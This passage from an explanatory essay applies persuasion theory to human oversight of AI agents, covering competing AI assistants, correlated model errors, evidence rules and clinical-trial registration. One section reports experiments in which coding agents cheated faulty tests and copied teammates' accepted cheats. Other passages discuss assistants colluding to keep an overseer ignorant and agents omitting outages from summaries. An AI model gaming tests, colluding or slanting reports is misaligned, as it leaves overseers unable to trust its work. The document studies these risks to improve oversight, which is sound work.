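The *convex hull* of the assistants' goals is the set of all their weighted averages, and Collina and colleagues require the doctor's goal to lie in it or close to it. Let u(a, y) be the value to her of action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to U_k be the same values for the k assistants. There must be a constant c and weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

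|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In words, some blend of the assistants' goals, shifted up or down by a fixed amount, never differs from the doctor's goal by more than ε. In the example each weight is 1/3, c is −1 and ε is 0. The doctor doesn't have to know the weights, as long as they exist.

### Earlier work on competing persuaders

The prosecutor who got 60 convictions from 30 guilty defendants was the only person reporting to the judge. A defence counsel who could commission her own complete investigation would reduce convictions to 30. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) asked in *Competition in Persuasion* whether competition generally makes people better informed. In slides on the same subject, they note that a long tradition assumes it does, and cite rules on media ownership, First Amendment law and adversarial courts.

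They answered that it depends on what each persuader can reveal. They identified the condition under which competitors always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each must be able to add any missing information alone, whatever the others reveal. Nobody can take back what a rival has disclosed, so any persuader who gains from further disclosure can bring it about.

Other results are mixed. Au and Kawai (2020) found in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* that rivals promoting their own proposals each disclose more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders revealed more in total than one. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that extra senders can leave the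 receiver worse off when disclosing verifiable facts is costly.

Ravindran and Cui (2020) proved in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that persuaders with exactly opposed interests usually reveal everything. Collina and colleagues point out that this result needs a different best action for every state of the world. An overseer who can only approve or refuse has two actions but many possible states, so the result does not apply. The convex hull condition does not require a different best action for every state, and it also allows the assistants to share some goals, such as keeping patients healthy.

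### Three guarantees for the doctor

In Collina and colleagues' model, each maker fixes in advance the rules its assistant will follow in conversation. The doctor knows these rules, questions the assistants and chooses a treatment. The results concern *equilibria*, in which no maker could do better by changing its own assistant's rules while the others keep theirs.

The first guarantee applies if a single assistant that shared the doctor's goal could tell her enough to find the best treatment. In every equilibrium, she then does at most 2ε worse with the biased assistants than with that ideal one.

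To see why, suppose the assistants withhold what they know about the patient in the table, and the doctor prescribes drug B. The assistants then score 5, 8 and 5, for a total of 18. If she prescribed drug A, they would score 9, 6 and 6, for a total of 21. Company B's assistant would lose two points, but company A's would gain four and company C's would gain one, so both of the assistants that gain have a reason to tell her what they know.

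The same reasoning applies to a rule that covers all patients. The three scores always add up to three times the patient's benefit plus 3. If silence makes patients worse off on average, it also makes at least one assistant worse off, and that assistant would do better to disclose everything. The doctor acts on the information in the same way whoever provides it. An assistant therefore can't control her decision for long by hiding something useful, because a rival gains by revealing it.

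In these terms, letting the doctor decide can help patients even though she trusts none of the assistants. Suppose patients come in three equally common types, and each drug scores 6 points for one type, 5 for another and 4 for the third. An assistant deciding alone would always prescribe its own drug, and patients would average 5. A doctor who hears only from that assistant may do no better, since it can keep quiet and she has no reason to prefer another drug. If she hears from all three assistants, patients average 6, so letting her decide adds an average of one point per patient.

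This guarantee assumes that the assistants all have the same information. It also assumes that the doctor, who has several conversations to interpret at once, knows how each assistant decides what to tell her and draws the right conclusions.

The second guarantee requires less planning. In each round the doctor tells every assistant how good she thinks each treatment is. At the end she chooses with some randomness, giving each treatment a probability proportional to e^(λ × her estimate). If λ is 1 and she estimates the drugs at 6, 5 and 4, she prescribes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This randomness makes her choices somewhat less accurate, but it also ensures that small differences in what she learns from different assistants change her decisions only slightly.

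She also needs her information and the assistants' information to be *substitutes*, so that learning one makes the other less useful. This condition fails in the file deletion game, where knowing the code type is of little use without knowing the computer's version. By the theorem's formulas, with three treatments rated from 0 to 1, getting every estimate to within 0.1 nine times out of ten could also take up to 90 trillion rounds of conversation. That is a worst case, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

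For the third guarantee, the doctor tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that gives her the best average results. Her result is again within 2ε of what an ideal assistant would achieve, with no assumption about who knows what. If the gap were larger, at least one assistant would prefer to become fully helpful and replace the chosen one. The doctor has to measure results, but she doesn't have to combine several accounts. Similarly, a manager choosing between hosting advisers needs to find out later how the approved moves turned out, because comparing advisers by how convincing they sounded would lead her to choose the best persuader.

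All this assumes a single user, or many with the same goal. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* considers users with different goals. It finds that if every provider must offer everyone the same model, the models can be uninformative in equilibrium, but tailoring models to each user restores a guarantee like the first one. With a single prosecutor, by contrast, judges gained when he couldn't tell how strict each of them was.

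### Advisers who ignore their rivals

The assistants also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show what can go wrong, using the example of a prosecutor and a defence counsel who each design an investigation as if the other didn't exist. The two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, so the condition holds.

Out of 90 defendants, 60 are guilty. Without any report the judge would convict everyone, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence counsel designs an investigation that makes 30 of the guilty look the same as the 30 who are innocent. The judge is undecided about these 60, so she acquits them and convicts the other 30. She is right about 60 defendants, the same number as if she had convicted everyone without a report.

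If the prosecutor had known the defence counsel's plan, he could have exposed the 30 guilty people it protected. Training a summarizer alone gives it no incentive to account for rivals, so an overseer who collects summaries from several such systems may be in the same position as this judge.

### Ratings of ethics and films

Collina and colleagues tested whether a blend of flawed raters can come closer to a target than any single rater. The first target was the set of ratings, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4.1-mini gave 1,000 ethical scenarios when instructed to answer as an ordinary person with common sense. GPT-4.1 then reworded these instructions 100 times, and each version produced its own ratings. The second target was the average rating people gave each film in the public MovieLens data set. The raters followed 100 rewordings of an instruction to judge films like a typical viewer.

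The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 variants, the best blend had about 52% less squared error than the best single variant on the ethical scenarios, and about 75% less on the films. It gave weight to only about 18 variants for the scenarios and 26 for the films. In another test, on opinion polls, blends of language models' answers matched individual people more closely than the best single model did.

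These results make the condition more plausible, but the formula limits the largest error for any action and state, whereas the researchers measured the average error. A blend that is close on 999 scenarios could still be badly wrong on the one that matters. In each of the first two tests, the variants were also a single model given differently worded instructions, and that same model had produced the target for the ethical scenarios. No variant tried to influence anyone, and nobody made a decision after reading the variants' ratings.

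To examine competition itself, the researchers computed equilibria of small games with three to five states, three to nine actions and up to six assistants. Each assistant sent one message, and the user picked the assistant that was best for her. Her result never fell below the guarantee, though in some games it only matched it. Adding a second assistant often produced a large part of the improvement. Competition does not always help when the convex hull condition fails, according to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. The assistants in these games played exact best replies, so the results can't show whether trained language models would compete in this way.

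### A bias that every assistant shares

On the films, a simple average of the 100 variants did worse than the best single variant. If their mistakes had been independent, averaging should have removed most of them, so many variants probably erred in the same direction. This is the main objection to relying on several advisers, and a little algebra shows how far it reaches. Write each assistant's goal as

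Uᵢ(a, y) = u(a, y) + bᵢ(a, y) + s(a, y),

where bᵢ is the assistant's own bias and s is a bias common to all of them. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted average is

u(a, y) + w₁b₁(a, y) + … + w_kb_k(a, y) + s(a, y).

The individual biases may cancel, but s remains in full, regardless of the weights or the number of assistants. The constant c can remove s only if s is the same for every action and state.

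Suppose each drug company's assistant also adds one point for any prescription, including a rival's. Going untreated is worth 6.5 to half of all patients, who would do better without a drug, and 3.5 to the other half. The doctor can't tell the two groups apart. The assistants tell her which drug suits each patient best, so she can get 6 by prescribing it, compared with an average of 5 by leaving patients untreated. She therefore prescribes to everyone.

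For a patient who doesn't need a drug, every assistant scores the prescription at 7 or more and no treatment at 6.5. None of them gains by telling the doctor that the drug is unnecessary, and a fourth drug company's assistant wouldn't either. The competition over which drug to use still works perfectly, but half of the doctor's patients lose half a point each.

Collina and colleagues offer another reason to expect the condition to hold. Developers may all be aiming at the user's goal and missing it in random directions, in which case the average of enough attempts will be close. Their formula is

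k > (ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With three actions and three states, values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, 295 assistants are enough. But the formula assumes that the misses are independent and centred on the right goal, and a shared bias moves the centre.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%.

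Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models share a hidden flaw. But the effect on an overseer comparing summaries is the same either way. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and designs, so we can't expect mistakes to become more varied on their own as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs. If 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20% of applicants would get no interview, compared with only 0.3% if the firms' choices were unrelated. Some applicants were probably a poor fit for every firm, but being screened by 20 models clearly doesn't give an applicant 20 independent chances.

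The same problem limits how much extra summarizers can help a manager. Suppose each summarizer fails to mention a serious outage 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, three of them will all miss it in 0.8% of cases. If half of each one's failures instead come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss it in about 10% of cases, and hiring seven more hardly lowers that figure.

The usual 90 good proposals worth 1 each and ten bad ones worth −5 each total 40 if the agent decides alone. If she refuses a proposal exactly when at least one summary mentions its flaw, one summarizer raises the total to 80. Three raise it to about 85 with the shared blind spot and almost 90 without it. The extra summaries still help, but the shared blind spot removes nearly half of what they could have added.

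### Agents that read each other's work

Advisers that start out different can also become alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. Their instructions forbade them to cheat the test but allowed them to report the fault.

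Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a shared record that showed its teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, but every OpenAI model Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat.

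Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped more, at least when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

Vaid's agents were writing code, and nobody has shown that slanted summaries spread in this way. But an overseer who lets her summarizers read each other's reports, with her past approvals attached, gives them a similar record. If she approved a proposal because of a one-sided summary, the other summarizers could see that one-sided summaries win approval. She can avoid this by having each summarizer write before it sees the others' work. They can't correct one another while working separately, so she might let them exchange criticism, but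 only after all the first versions are in.

Choosing a model from another maker made a large difference in these experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Even if one maker's model resists one kind of pressure, an overseer can't assume that this maker's models will always be the independent advisers.

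### Collusion and the choice of advisers

The guarantees rule out gains for an assistant that changes its rule alone, but they don't settle whether several could gain by agreement. In the first version of the doctor's example, the three companies' total score falls whenever patients do worse. If the companies agreed to keep her ignorant, at least one would lose, and the others' gains would be too small to compensate it fully.

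That protection is weak if the assistants care little about patients. If each gave a patient's benefit only a hundredth of the weight the doctor does, the three together would lose 0.03 points for every point the patient lost through their silence. A small payment or threat could then sustain an agreement to stay silent. Assistants that deal with each other every day could also punish a rival's disclosure with one of their own. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model, which has fixed rules, may suit AI systems less well once they retain more memory between conversations.

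When all the assistants gain from the same omission, as with patients who need no drug, they can all make it without coordinating. Using assistants from different makers may not help much. On the leaderboard where models shared 60% of their wrong answers, having the same maker added only about two percentage points to that overlap after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

Giving summarizers different data can fix a separate problem, missing information. Summarizers that read only the agent's log will miss whatever it omits, as would a critic that read only the log. A summarizer that searches the hosting company's public incident reports might find an outage that the agent never looked for, even if both are copies of the same model. But more sources won't help if the summarizer treats outages as unimportant.

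The most direct way to deal with a bias that advisers share is to add an adviser with different incentives. Suppose the doctor adds an assistant from a health insurer, which values patients' benefit but adds three points for no treatment. This assistant gains by telling her which patients don't need a drug. If it has a weight of 2/5 and each of the others has 1/5, every option gets the same bonus of 1.2, and the weighted average again ranks the options as the doctor would.

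The doctor still has to read four accounts and allow for the motives behind each. She would also know that she needed the insurer only if she already suspected that some of her patients were better off without a drug.

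## Rules of evidence set by a listener who can check one fact

An overseer with only one agent and no rival adviser can still decide beforehand what a report has to show before she says yes. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how much she can gain this way even if she can verify very little herself. In their model, a speaker knows two facts and wants a yes whatever the truth is. The listener can check only one of the facts. She announces her rule, and he then does whatever gives him the best chance of a yes. In one of their examples, a job applicant has worked for two employers, and the recruiter has time to interview only one of the employers.

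The speaker stands for the agent and the listener for the overseer. Suppose the agent proposes moving to a hosting company, and only the company's scores on price and reliability matter. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The move is right if the scores add up to at least 1, which happens half the time.

### Four rules for a single check

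We can draw each possible proposal as a point in a square, with its price score along one side and its reliability score along the other. The chance of a mistake is the area of the region where the manager gives the wrong answer.

If she always agrees, she is wrong about every bad proposal, or 1/2 of the time.

If she always checks the price and agrees when it scores at least 1/2, she makes two kinds of mistake. She approves companies with a good price whose reliability is too low to make up the total, and these fill a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8. She also refuses companies whose high reliability would have made up for a poor price, and these fill another triangle of the same size, so she is wrong 1/4 of the time.

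Now suppose the agent chooses which score she checks, and she agrees if it is at least 1/2. She never refuses a good proposal, because two scores below 1/2 can't add up to 1. But the agent can also get her to accept every bad proposal that has one score of at least 1/2. These proposals fill two triangles, each with area 1/8, so she is again wrong 1/4 of the time.

Finally, suppose she lets the agent choose but demands a score of at least 2/3. The bad proposals that pass fill two right triangles with legs of 1/3 and an area of 1/18 each. She also refuses good proposals whose scores are both below 2/3 but add up to at least 1, and these fill a third triangle with an area of 1/18. In total, she is wrong 3/18, or 1/6, of the time.

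| Rule | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | All mistakes | Value of her say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always check the price, agree at 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 25 points |
| Agent chooses the score, agree at 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 25 points |
| Agent chooses the score, agree at 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 | 33 points |

The last column compares her accuracy with that of an agent deciding alone, which would approve everything and be right half the time. For any standard z of at least 1/2, her chance of a mistake is

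(1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2,

where (1 − z)² is the share of wrong approvals and the rest is the share of wrong refusals. The total is lowest at z = 2/3. If a wrong approval costs five times as much as a wrong refusal, as with the proposals worth 1 and −5, the best standard rises to 6/7.

So the manager gains by letting the agent choose the evidence, even though its aim is always to get a yes, as long as she raises her standard to allow for that choice. A price score of 0.6 would be mildly good news if she had picked the price herself, but it is bad news when the agent could have shown her either score, because the other one is probably lower. In the housing exercise, choosing the facts case by case helped a reader whose algorithm aimed to make her right, and here it helps the manager without that assumption.

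In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) had people play games based on this model in a laboratory and found that evidence helped the receiver.

### Why no other rule does better

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the lowest possible error rate in this case is 1/6. For example, a good proposal might score 0.6 on both price and reliability, while one bad proposal scores 0.6 on price and 0.3 on reliability, and another scores 0.3 on price and 0.6 on reliability. If the agent can get the good proposal approved by having the manager check its price, it can also get the first bad proposal approved that way. If it has her check reliability instead, the second bad proposal can pass too. So under any rule, the manager's chances of a mistake on these three proposals add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein fit enough such groups into the square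 of possible scores, without overlap, to show that she must be wrong at least 1/6 of the time.

Checking at random doesn't help here either. Suppose the agent has to state both scores, and the listener then tosses a coin to decide which one to check and refuses if it was false. For a bad proposal, the agent will report one score truthfully and exaggerate the other, so half the time she will check the true one. She is therefore wrong 1/4 of the time.

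Random checks do help when one fact alone gives no information about the claim. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one. Suppose each testimony takes one of ten forms, all equally likely. If the judge always believes the lawyer, she is wrong 10% of the time, and the best rule without randomization lowers this only to 9%. If the lawyer must first state what both witnesses said, and the judge tosses a coin to choose which one to question, she is wrong 5% of the time. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification*, found that a receiver who checks one dimension at random can in many cases learn everything the sender knows, though this depends on how the sender's payoff varies with the receiver's beliefs.

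### Two favourable facts out of five

A rule can also specify which facts count together. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) considers five facts, each equally likely to support a proposal or not. Accepting the proposal is right if at least three of them support it, but the speaker can present only two.

If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, she is wrong whenever exactly two facts support the proposal, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible cases, or 31%. She would do equally well by always reading the same two facts herself. But she can divide the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, perhaps three about reliability and two about cost, and accept only two supporting facts from the same group. Among any three supporting facts, at least two belong to the same group, so the speaker can still defend every good proposal. A bad proposal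 now passes only if its two supporting facts share a group, which is true of four of the ten pairs. The listener is wrong in 4 of 32 cases, or 12.5%, and no rule does better.

The listener gets this improvement without checking any more facts. The speaker still gives two true facts in each report, chosen to get a yes, but her rules now limit which two he can combine.

### A standard she would not regret

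An overseer might worry that she will want to break her own rule once she has read the report. In the hosting example she won't. Suppose the agent shows her the higher of the two scores, t. The hidden score is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to t, and the move is right if it is at least 1 − t. For t above 1/2, the chance of this is

(2t − 1)/t,

which is 33% when t is 0.6, 50% when it is 2/3 and 75% when it is 0.8. The manager will want to say yes above 2/3 and no below it, just as her rule requires.

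A naive reader who saw a score of 0.6 would put the chance at 60%, but if she follows the rule anyway, she decides as well as a sophisticated reader. This may be the best practical argument for fixing a standard beforehand. Many people in Enke's experiment failed to correct for selection on their own. With a fixed standard, someone can work out the correction once, without time pressure, and a tired overseer only has to compare a score with 2/3.

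Glazer and Rubinstein prove that whenever the number of possible cases is finite and the answer is yes or no, every best rule is one the listener could reasonably follow after hearing the speaker. But whether the listener wants to follow it can depend on how she expects the speaker to behave. In their example, a television producer wants a guest with firm views. Of the possible guests, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% have no firm views but can pose as either, and 30% have nothing to say. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who states a view, even though this will be a mistake for the 30% who pose. If half of the posers pretend to be doves, a guest who talks like a dove is genuine four times in seven, and the producer is willing to follow the rule. If they all pretend to be doves, only two in five such guests are genuine, and the producer would rather turn them away.

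The result can also fail when the listener has a third option. In a version of their counterexample adapted to the manager, she can move all her records, move a few as a trial, or leave them where they are. A full move is right 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, there is a fault that the agent can show or hide, and only a trial is right. The right kind of move is worth 1 to her, the wrong kind −1, and no move 0. The agent prefers a full move to a trial and a trial to no move.

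The overseer does best to announce that she will allow a trial if the agent shows her a fault and will stay put if it doesn't. The agent then shows her every fault, and she averages 0.6. But when it shows her none, she knows that there is none and is tempted to approve the full move. If the agent expects her to give in, it will hide the faults, and she will average at most 0.2. An overseer who can approve part of a proposal may therefore need a binding commitment that one who can only say yes or no does not.

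### When binding oneself adds nothing

For decisions that come in degrees, such as how large a budget to grant, *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives general conditions under which a listener gains nothing by committing to a policy in advance. In the paper's example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30.

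Without an announced policy, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean can't tell them from those who have none, and she pays everyone in this mixed group its average value of 50. Promising a policy in advance wouldn't help her. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, she would have to pay more for bad evidence than for none. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so the promise would make salaries less accurate overall.

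The theorem requires that people can hide evidence but not invent it, that they always want a higher reward, and that the listener's satisfaction falls steadily the further she moves from the reward she considers right. It also assumes that telling the whole truth has a slight natural advantage. The result no longer holds if a professor's wishes depend on what he knows. Suppose half of all professors have bad evidence and half have none, and those with bad evidence want a salary near 50 because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. If the dean announces no policy, no professor shows evidence, and all of them get 45. If she promises 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, those with bad evidence are willing to show it, and she pays each professor much closer to what he is worth.

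An agent that simply wants approval, or the largest budget it can get, resembles the first group of professors. An overseer who reads such an agent's reports shrewdly has little need for a binding policy. Her need is greater if she reads them naively, or if the agent's aims vary from case to case in ways she could use to tell the cases apart.

### What an announced rule teaches

The 2/3 standard works even if the agent knows it, because the agent can't change the score that the manager checks. Publishing a standard is riskier when the manager can't check anything. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) begins with a true story from a Tel Aviv bar. The hostess told a man that the bar was full and that he could get in only if he was meeting a friend inside. He said that his friend was inside, and later explained that he wouldn't have known which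 lie to tell without her help.

Glazer and Rubinstein studied whether a listener can word her conditions so that they help only the right people find a lie that works. In their example, a committee wants to hire people with consistent preferences among three plans, a, b and c. It announces four conditions, one of which is that anyone who prefers a to both b and c must also prefer c to b. Bob's honest ranking is a, b, c, which is consistent but breaks this condition, so he says he prefers c to b and passes.

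Carol prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. This breaks a different condition, that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. She changes her answer about a and c, which gives her Bob's original ranking, and she fails. The committee hires Bob and rejects Carol, as it wanted to, although both of them lied.

This depends on people correcting the one answer that a condition mentions and giving up if they still fail. Many people behave somewhat like this. In a web experiment, Glazer and Rubinstein asked people for their bedtime, favourite cake and date of birth. They then listed six restrictions on the answers and asked what people would say if they badly wanted to enter a lottery and nobody could check.

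| People whose true answers | Gave answers that passed |
|---|---|
| already met the restrictions | 80% |
| broke a restriction that pointed to a passing set of answers | 54% |
| broke a restriction that pointed to a failing set of answers | 36% |

Of those in the middle row who succeeded, 68% gave the very answers to which the restriction had pointed them.

An AI agent would be much harder to confuse than a person. Three questions with two possible answers each allow only eight combinations, and a program can try them all. If an overseer asks an agent to declare that it has considered the risks, consulted the log and found no serious problem, she has told it what to write. Making the declaration more complicated would hinder an honest human more than a dishonest machine. The overseer needs conditions that the agent can meet only by producing something she can check.

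Even then, the agent may adapt its investigation to the standard. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) considers a sender who secretly chooses what to find out. In the opening example, the news has a 25% chance of being good, and the sender can prove only that the chance is at least 50%. The sender then investigates just enough to end up either at exactly 50% or with proof that the news is bad, so the news is bad in half of the cases that meet the standard. If the receiver can rely only on conclusive proof, the sender does best to find out the whole truth and report it. But investigation is free in this model, and many of an overseer's questions have no conclusive answer.

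### What the overseer has to know

The 2/3 standard is right only if the manager knows how the scores are distributed. If every company scores at least 1/2 on both counts, all proposals are good and she wrongly refuses one in nine, so her say is worth −11 points. Suppose instead that cheap companies save money on maintenance, so that the two scores always add up to 0.9. No proposal is then good, but the agent can still show a score of 2/3 or more about half the time.

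Random checking can still limit a listener's errors when she knows only the share δ of proposals that are good, provided she can recognise a good one when she has both facts. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that refusing every proposal is wrong δ of the time, while having the agent state both facts and checking one at random is wrong at most (1 − δ)/2 of the time. The smaller of these two values is never above 1/3, whatever the distribution.

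The listener also has to know which facts matter. If a hosting company's handling of private data matters but she has never thought of it, the agent can meet her standards for price and reliability without mentioning it. More evidence about the price and reliability scores won't reveal the omission.

An acceptance rule may be useless if no evidence can prove that a proposal is good. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives the example of an aircraft maker whose new design is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the maker has evidence of a fault two times in three, and may conceal it. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one. She can't tell whether a maker that reports no fault is hiding one, so she rejects every design and gets 0. If she could make the company hand over all its test results, she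 would approve every design with no recorded fault. Of all designs, half would be good and approved, and a sixth would be bad and approved, so her average gain would be 1/2 − 2/6 = 1/6. The regulator therefore needs a rule about what a report must contain, since she gains nothing from a rule about what evidence she will accept.

### A format for the hosting report

As an illustration, a manager could combine the two kinds of rule by requiring four things of any agent that proposes a new hosting company:

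1. the best reason for the move, with a pointer to the entry in the raw record that proves it, which has to meet a standard she set beforehand;
2. the company's longest outage in the past two years, with a pointer to the log entry, or a statement that the log shows none;
3. the strongest other objection the agent found, also with a pointer;
4. a list of the sources it searched.

An agent could leave a serious outage out of an ordinary summary, but the item about outages forces it to either report the outage or tell a lie that she can disprove.

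How much the overseer gains by naming the fact she wants depends on whether the agent will lie. Suppose that, of the usual 90 good proposals and ten bad ones, only the bad ones have a serious outage among the 40 entries in their logs. If the agent omits things but never lies, it reports all ten outages, she refuses those proposals, and her power to refuse adds 50. If it lies every time and she reads five random entries from each log, she catches it one time in eight, and her power to refuse adds only about 6. But since she knows which fact she wants, she can instead sort each log by length of outage and read the top entry, provided that the agent can't edit the log.

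The manager can't verify that an objection is the strongest one by checking a single fact, because strength is a matter of judgement. An agent that overrates savings might honestly present a cancellation fee as the strongest objection. A critic could search for a stronger one, but the manager would still have to decide between the two. The agent also chooses which company to propose. If the manager announces that she refuses any company with an outage of more than an hour, the agent has a reason to propose companies that publish no outage logs. She would therefore have to treat a missing log as a failure too.

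Each required item also takes up space that the agent could have used for something more informative about this particular company, as with the fixed list of facts about homes. The manager might therefore require only the items she would most regret missing and leave the rest to the agent. Similarly, researchers running clinical trials must declare their main outcomes in advance but can still decide what else to report.

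## Clinical trial reports after outcomes had to be declared in advance

Medicine has tried such a format on a large scale. In a randomized clinical trial, researchers choose at random which patients get a new treatment and which get a placebo or an older treatment. The researchers know far more about the results than the doctors who read their report, and they often want the treatment to look good. The researchers are like the agent, and the doctors are like the overseer.

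A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and its trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a *statistically significant* benefit, meaning one that luck alone would rarely produce. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%.

A report of that one outcome would be true but would mislead nearly every reader. Outcomes in real trials tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure, but researchers can also choose among definitions of the same outcome. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study that applied eight definitions of bleeding to one trial's data. The odds ratio was 0.23 under one definition, which would be a very large benefit, and 0.94 under another,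 close to no effect.

The best-known example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers. The drug did not differ significantly from a placebo on either of the two primary outcomes the researchers had designated, according to a 2003 letter quoted in 1boringoldman's *the lesson of Study 329*. The 2001 journal article nevertheless called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective". Doshi (2015), in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*, reports that independent researchers reviewed the original trial documents and concluded that the drug was neither.

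### One outcome named beforehand

A *trial registry* is a public database where researchers make a dated record of what they plan to measure. They name a *primary outcome*, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment, and list the others as secondary. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2005 a committee of medical journal editors announced that its member journals would no longer consider unregistered trials, as Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) recount in *COMPare*. Hundreds of journals also endorse the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which ask researchers to report every outcome they declared. Researchers may still change an outcome after the trial has begun, but they must disclose and explain the change.

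The table shows what this is worth to a reader when 20 of 100 new treatments work and the other 80 do nothing. Using a treatment that works has a value of 1, and using a useless one has a value of −1 because of its price and side effects. The companies that make the treatments would sell all 100, while the reader approves every treatment whose report shows a significant benefit. The table assumes that each trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and that a working treatment has an 80% chance of showing a benefit on any one of them.

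| Arrangement | Working treatments approved | Useless treatments approved | Total | Value of the reader's say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies decide | 20 | 80 | −60 | 0 |
| The reader decides, researchers pick the outcome afterwards | 20 | 32 | −12 | 48 |
| The reader decides, researchers report the outcome they declared | 16 | 2 | 14 | 74 |

This reader is naive. A sophisticated reader would realise that only 20 of the 52 treatments in the second row work and refuse them all, for a total of 0. Declaring the outcome in advance helps her too, because it lets her tell most of the working treatments from the useless ones.

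### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares earlier and later results from 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before their results were published, but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

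Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier share.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. More comparisons with effective older treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo, are an unlikely cause, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Companies took part in nearly all of the later trials, and their influence should have raised the success rate. A shortage of good new drugs is also an unlikely cause, because regulators had already approved all the treatments. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that routine care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI was also much more closely involved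 in the later trials.

The choice of outcomes also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. But by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, this change can't explain the whole fall. Among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

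A more serious problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000. Researchers registered these trials before publication, but many probably after the trial had begun, so the registry entries don't prove that they chose the outcomes before seeing any data. Few very large trials succeed in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but with 55 trials and so many other changes around 2000, nobody can say how much.

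### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

A declared outcome helps readers only if someone compares it with the published one. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed by CONSORT as endorsers. Whenever the team found an undisclosed discrepancy, it sent the journal a letter for publication.

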